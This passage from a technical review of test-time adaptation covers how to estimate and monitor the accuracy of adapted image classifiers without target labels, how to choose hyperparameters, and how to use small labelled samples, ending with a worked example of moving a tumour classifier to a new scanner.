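Press and colleagues turned disagreement into an estimate of accuracy, called Weighted Flips (WF), in *The Entropy Enigma*. If the features are already well clustered, as they tend to be when the model is accurate, entropy minimisation should change few predictions. The method records the predictions for 1,000 images, adapts the model with RDumb for 1,000 steps, and computes

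WF = Σᵢ flipᵢ × cᵢ

where flipᵢ is 1 if the predicted class of image i has changed and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the percentile of the image's initial confidence, from 0 to 1. A confident prediction that changes counts for more than a doubtful one.

A curve then converts WF into accuracy. Press and colleagues fitted it to labelled ImageNet images, both clean ones and ones with held-out types of noise:

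estimated accuracy (%) = 75.66 − 0.32 × WF + 0.00036 × WF²

If 200 of the 1,000 images change class and their average percentile is 0.4, WF is 80 and the estimate is about 52%. If their average percentile is 0.6 instead, WF is 120 and the estimate drops to about 42%.

The table compares WF with four earlier estimators on 23 datasets.

| Method | Basis of the estimate | Mean error (points) | Largest error on one dataset (points) |
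|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Average confidence | 26.02 | 99.90 |
| DoC | Change in average confidence since the source data | 22.29 | 96.34 |
| ATC | Share of images above a learned confidence threshold | 11.81 | 99.90 |
| COT | Distance between the outputs on source and target data | 8.17 | 30.38 |
| WF | Predictions that change during adaptation | 5.75 | 21.61 |

Average confidence did worst on a set of deliberately obfuscated images, where the network misclassified almost every image with very high confidence. COT was more accurate than WF on all four collections of corrupted images, so WF's lead comes from other kinds of shift. The same curve also worked on other architectures without refitting.

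WF is a limited check on adaptation. Press and colleagues link the flips to the pretrained model's accuracy, so WF indicates how severe the shift was, not how well the model adapted to it. Fitting the curve requires labelled examples of shifted data, which a developer would have to simulate for tissue slides. The average error of nearly 6 points is also as large as many of the gains a user would want to detect.

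*AETTA* (2024) estimates the adapted model's accuracy on each batch before the next update. It runs the batch once normally and several times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The estimated error is the average share of images on which the dropout runs disagree with the normal run. If they disagree on 12% of images on average, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

AETTA needs no source data or fitted curve, but its theory assumes a form of calibration that entropy minimisation tends to destroy. A collapsed model and its dropout copies would also predict the same wrong class, so raw disagreement between them would miss these errors without a further safeguard.

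### An alarm for failing models

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm that sounds when the error rate has risen too far above its level on the source data. It calls a prediction uncertain when its confidence falls below a threshold. For ordinary error rates, the alarm relies on the bound

average error so far ≥ share of target predictions that are uncertain − share of source predictions that were uncertain but right

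If 30% of target predictions are uncertain, and 6% of source predictions were uncertain but correct, at least 24% of the target predictions are wrong. The alarm sounds when this lower bound exceeds the source error plus a tolerance, usually 5 percentage points, after allowing for sampling error. If the assumptions hold, the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream is at most 20%.

Tent makes predictions more confident as it runs, so a fixed threshold would soon flag almost nothing. Schirmer and colleagues therefore reset the threshold after every update, using the adapted model's results on 1,000 labelled source images. Strict source-free adaptation doesn't allow this use of source images, but it probably explains why the alarm also detects collapse, since a collapsed model gets most of the source images wrong too. When they forced Tent to collapse with a very high learning rate, the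 alarm went off shortly afterwards. On severe Gaussian noise, it went off within 25 steps for every method tested, and it did not go off on ordinary ImageNet images.

The bound fails if uncertain predictions are right much more often on the target data than on the source data. Schirmer and colleagues found that this rarely happened with adapted models, but a user would need target labels to confirm it. The bound also assumes independent data, and a run of patches from one patient would violate that assumption.

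The alarm can be slow because it tracks an average over the whole stream. If the error rate is 10% for 900 batches and then jumps to 60%, the average takes another 100 batches to reach 15%.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Every method that trains has settings, such as the learning rate, and many published results depend on choosing them with labelled target data. Eastwood and colleagues chose theirs this way and acknowledge that real users rarely have such labels. Tuning is especially hard online because each update affects every later batch. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) benchmarked ten methods to address inconsistent settings in earlier work. According to Cygert and colleagues, however, its comparisons also used the true labels to choose settings, so they show the best the methods can achieve.

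Cygert and colleagues made the choice more realistic. They ran each method with 8 or 16 combinations of settings, then picked one by each of several rules:

- the lowest entropy on the target data
- the most consistent predictions when the images are altered
- the best accuracy on a different benchmark
- the best accuracy on source data after adaptation
- the best accuracy on 100 randomly chosen target images with labels

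| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100-C: Tent | EATA | SAR | ImageNet-C: Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 53.6 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Lowest entropy | 5.3 | 21.0 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Most consistent | 59.6 | 58.6 | 48.8 | 29.8 | 23.4 | 31.2 |
| Different benchmark | 59.6 | 61.9 | 45.7 | 31.1 | 14.6 | 28.7 |
| Source accuracy | 59.9 | 61.8 | 59.5 | 28.0 | 28.9 | 27.1 |
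| 100 target labels | 59.2 | 62.0 | 59.3 | 30.3 | 32.3 | 30.9 |
| All target labels | 60.2 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 31.3 |

Choosing the setting with the lowest entropy was the worst rule in every column. Choosing by source accuracy never gave a setting that did worse than no adaptation on these two benchmarks, though it often missed the best one. Choosing with 100 target labels usually came within about a point of choosing with all of them, except for EATA on ImageNet-C.

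Realistic tuning also changed the ranking of the methods. When all the labels were available, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth, but Tent beat EATA under four of the five label-free rules. Methods with more settings can benefit more from labels, but without them there are more settings to get wrong. MEMO was the least sensitive to its settings, but it resets the model for every image and runs about ten times more slowly than the others.

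Rusak and colleagues recommend choosing settings on held-out ImageNet-C corruptions and then using them everywhere. Results on a different benchmark show that this transfer often works but can fail. Transfer became riskier when Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C stream ten times. Tent then reached 28.7% accuracy with transferred settings, compared with 60.4% with the best ones.

Settings may also fail to transfer between models, and Sheng and colleagues call tuning at test time an open problem. They used each method's recommended settings on both CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss. On SigLIP, TPT was the only one of seven methods to beat the unadapted model on the specialised datasets, by just 0.2 points.

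### What a small labelled sample can show

For a random sample of n labelled images on which the model's accuracy is a, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

At 85% accuracy, 100 labels give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and 400 give about 3.5. A hundred labels are therefore enough to detect a collapse or a badly failed adaptation, but not to distinguish a model with 85% accuracy from one with 88%.

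The formula assumes that the images are independent, but patches from the same slide are not. If a laboratory labels 40 patches from each of ten slides, and errors on the same slide have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 labels give about as much information as 82 independent ones, and the margin grows to nearly 8 points. Labelling a few patches from each of many slides is a better use of a pathologist's time.

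Fewer labels are needed when the aim is to compare two models. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), which studies how to use a small label budget, points out that one label can be used to score every candidate model on the same image. It also examines how quickly new labels can replace outdated ones when the data drift.

Only images on which two models disagree can affect which is more accurate. Suppose two tumour classifiers disagree on 20% of patches and the adapted one is right on three quarters of those, making it 10 percentage points more accurate overall. Labelling 100 random patches would measure that gain to within about 8.5 points, while labelling 100 patches on which the classifiers disagree would measure it to within about 3.4.

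### A classifier moved to a new scanner

A laboratory might receive a tumour classifier from another hospital, with its stored histograms, and use it on images from a different scanner. Staff plan to send low-confidence patches to a second pathologist. The counts in this example are invented, but the accuracies resemble those Eastwood and colleagues measured with 500 patches per class.

The tissue is the same kind and only the recording has changed, so the laboratory chooses BUFR. It expects to keep the scanner for years, so it adapts offline. Half of the source patches contained tumour, and BUFR would correct for a different proportion as if it were an error. A pathologist therefore marks regions that should yield roughly equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, and the laboratory takes 1,000 patches from them. It uses the learning rate that worked best when the developer simulated colour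 changes on source slides.

The laboratory then runs the frozen model, the normalised model and the BUFR model on the 1,000 patches.

| | Frozen | Normalisation alone | BUFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches classified as tumour | 8% | 43% | 48% |
| Disagreement with BUFR | 42% | 12% | – |

The frozen model finds tumour in far too few patches. Both adapted models find it in close to the expected half, and neither has collapsed. Their accuracies can differ by at most 12 points, but the table does not show which is better.

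To find out which model is more accurate, a pathologist labels the 120 patches on which BUFR and normalisation disagree. BUFR is right on 84 of them and normalisation on 36, so BUFR classifies 48 more of the 1,000 patches correctly, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. If normalisation had been right more often, the laboratory would have kept that simpler model.

Those 120 patches are unusually difficult, so they cannot show BUFR's overall accuracy. The pathologist labels another 100 patches, chosen at random, and BUFR is right on 88 of them, so its accuracy is 88%, give or take about 6 points. Its average confidence on the same patches is 98%, which is too high, so the laboratory uses these labels to fit a temperature.

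With two classes, a temperature changes the confidence scores but not their order. The laboratory therefore also checks how many of the 12 errors are among the 20 least confident patches. If nine are, reviewing that fifth of the patches would catch most of the errors. If only three are, confidence is hardly better than picking patches at random, and staff need another way to choose which patches to review.

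Finally, the laboratory freezes the adapted model and labels 100 new random patches every few months, and after any change of stain or scanner. This would reveal a fall in accuracy to 70%, but probably not a fall to 85%. If the developer has supplied labelled source patches, the laboratory could also try the alarm designed by Schirmer and colleagues, but the alarm would need a wider tolerance. The model's error at its original hospital was only 0.7%, so with a tolerance of 5 points, an error rate of 12% could set off the alarm almost immediately.
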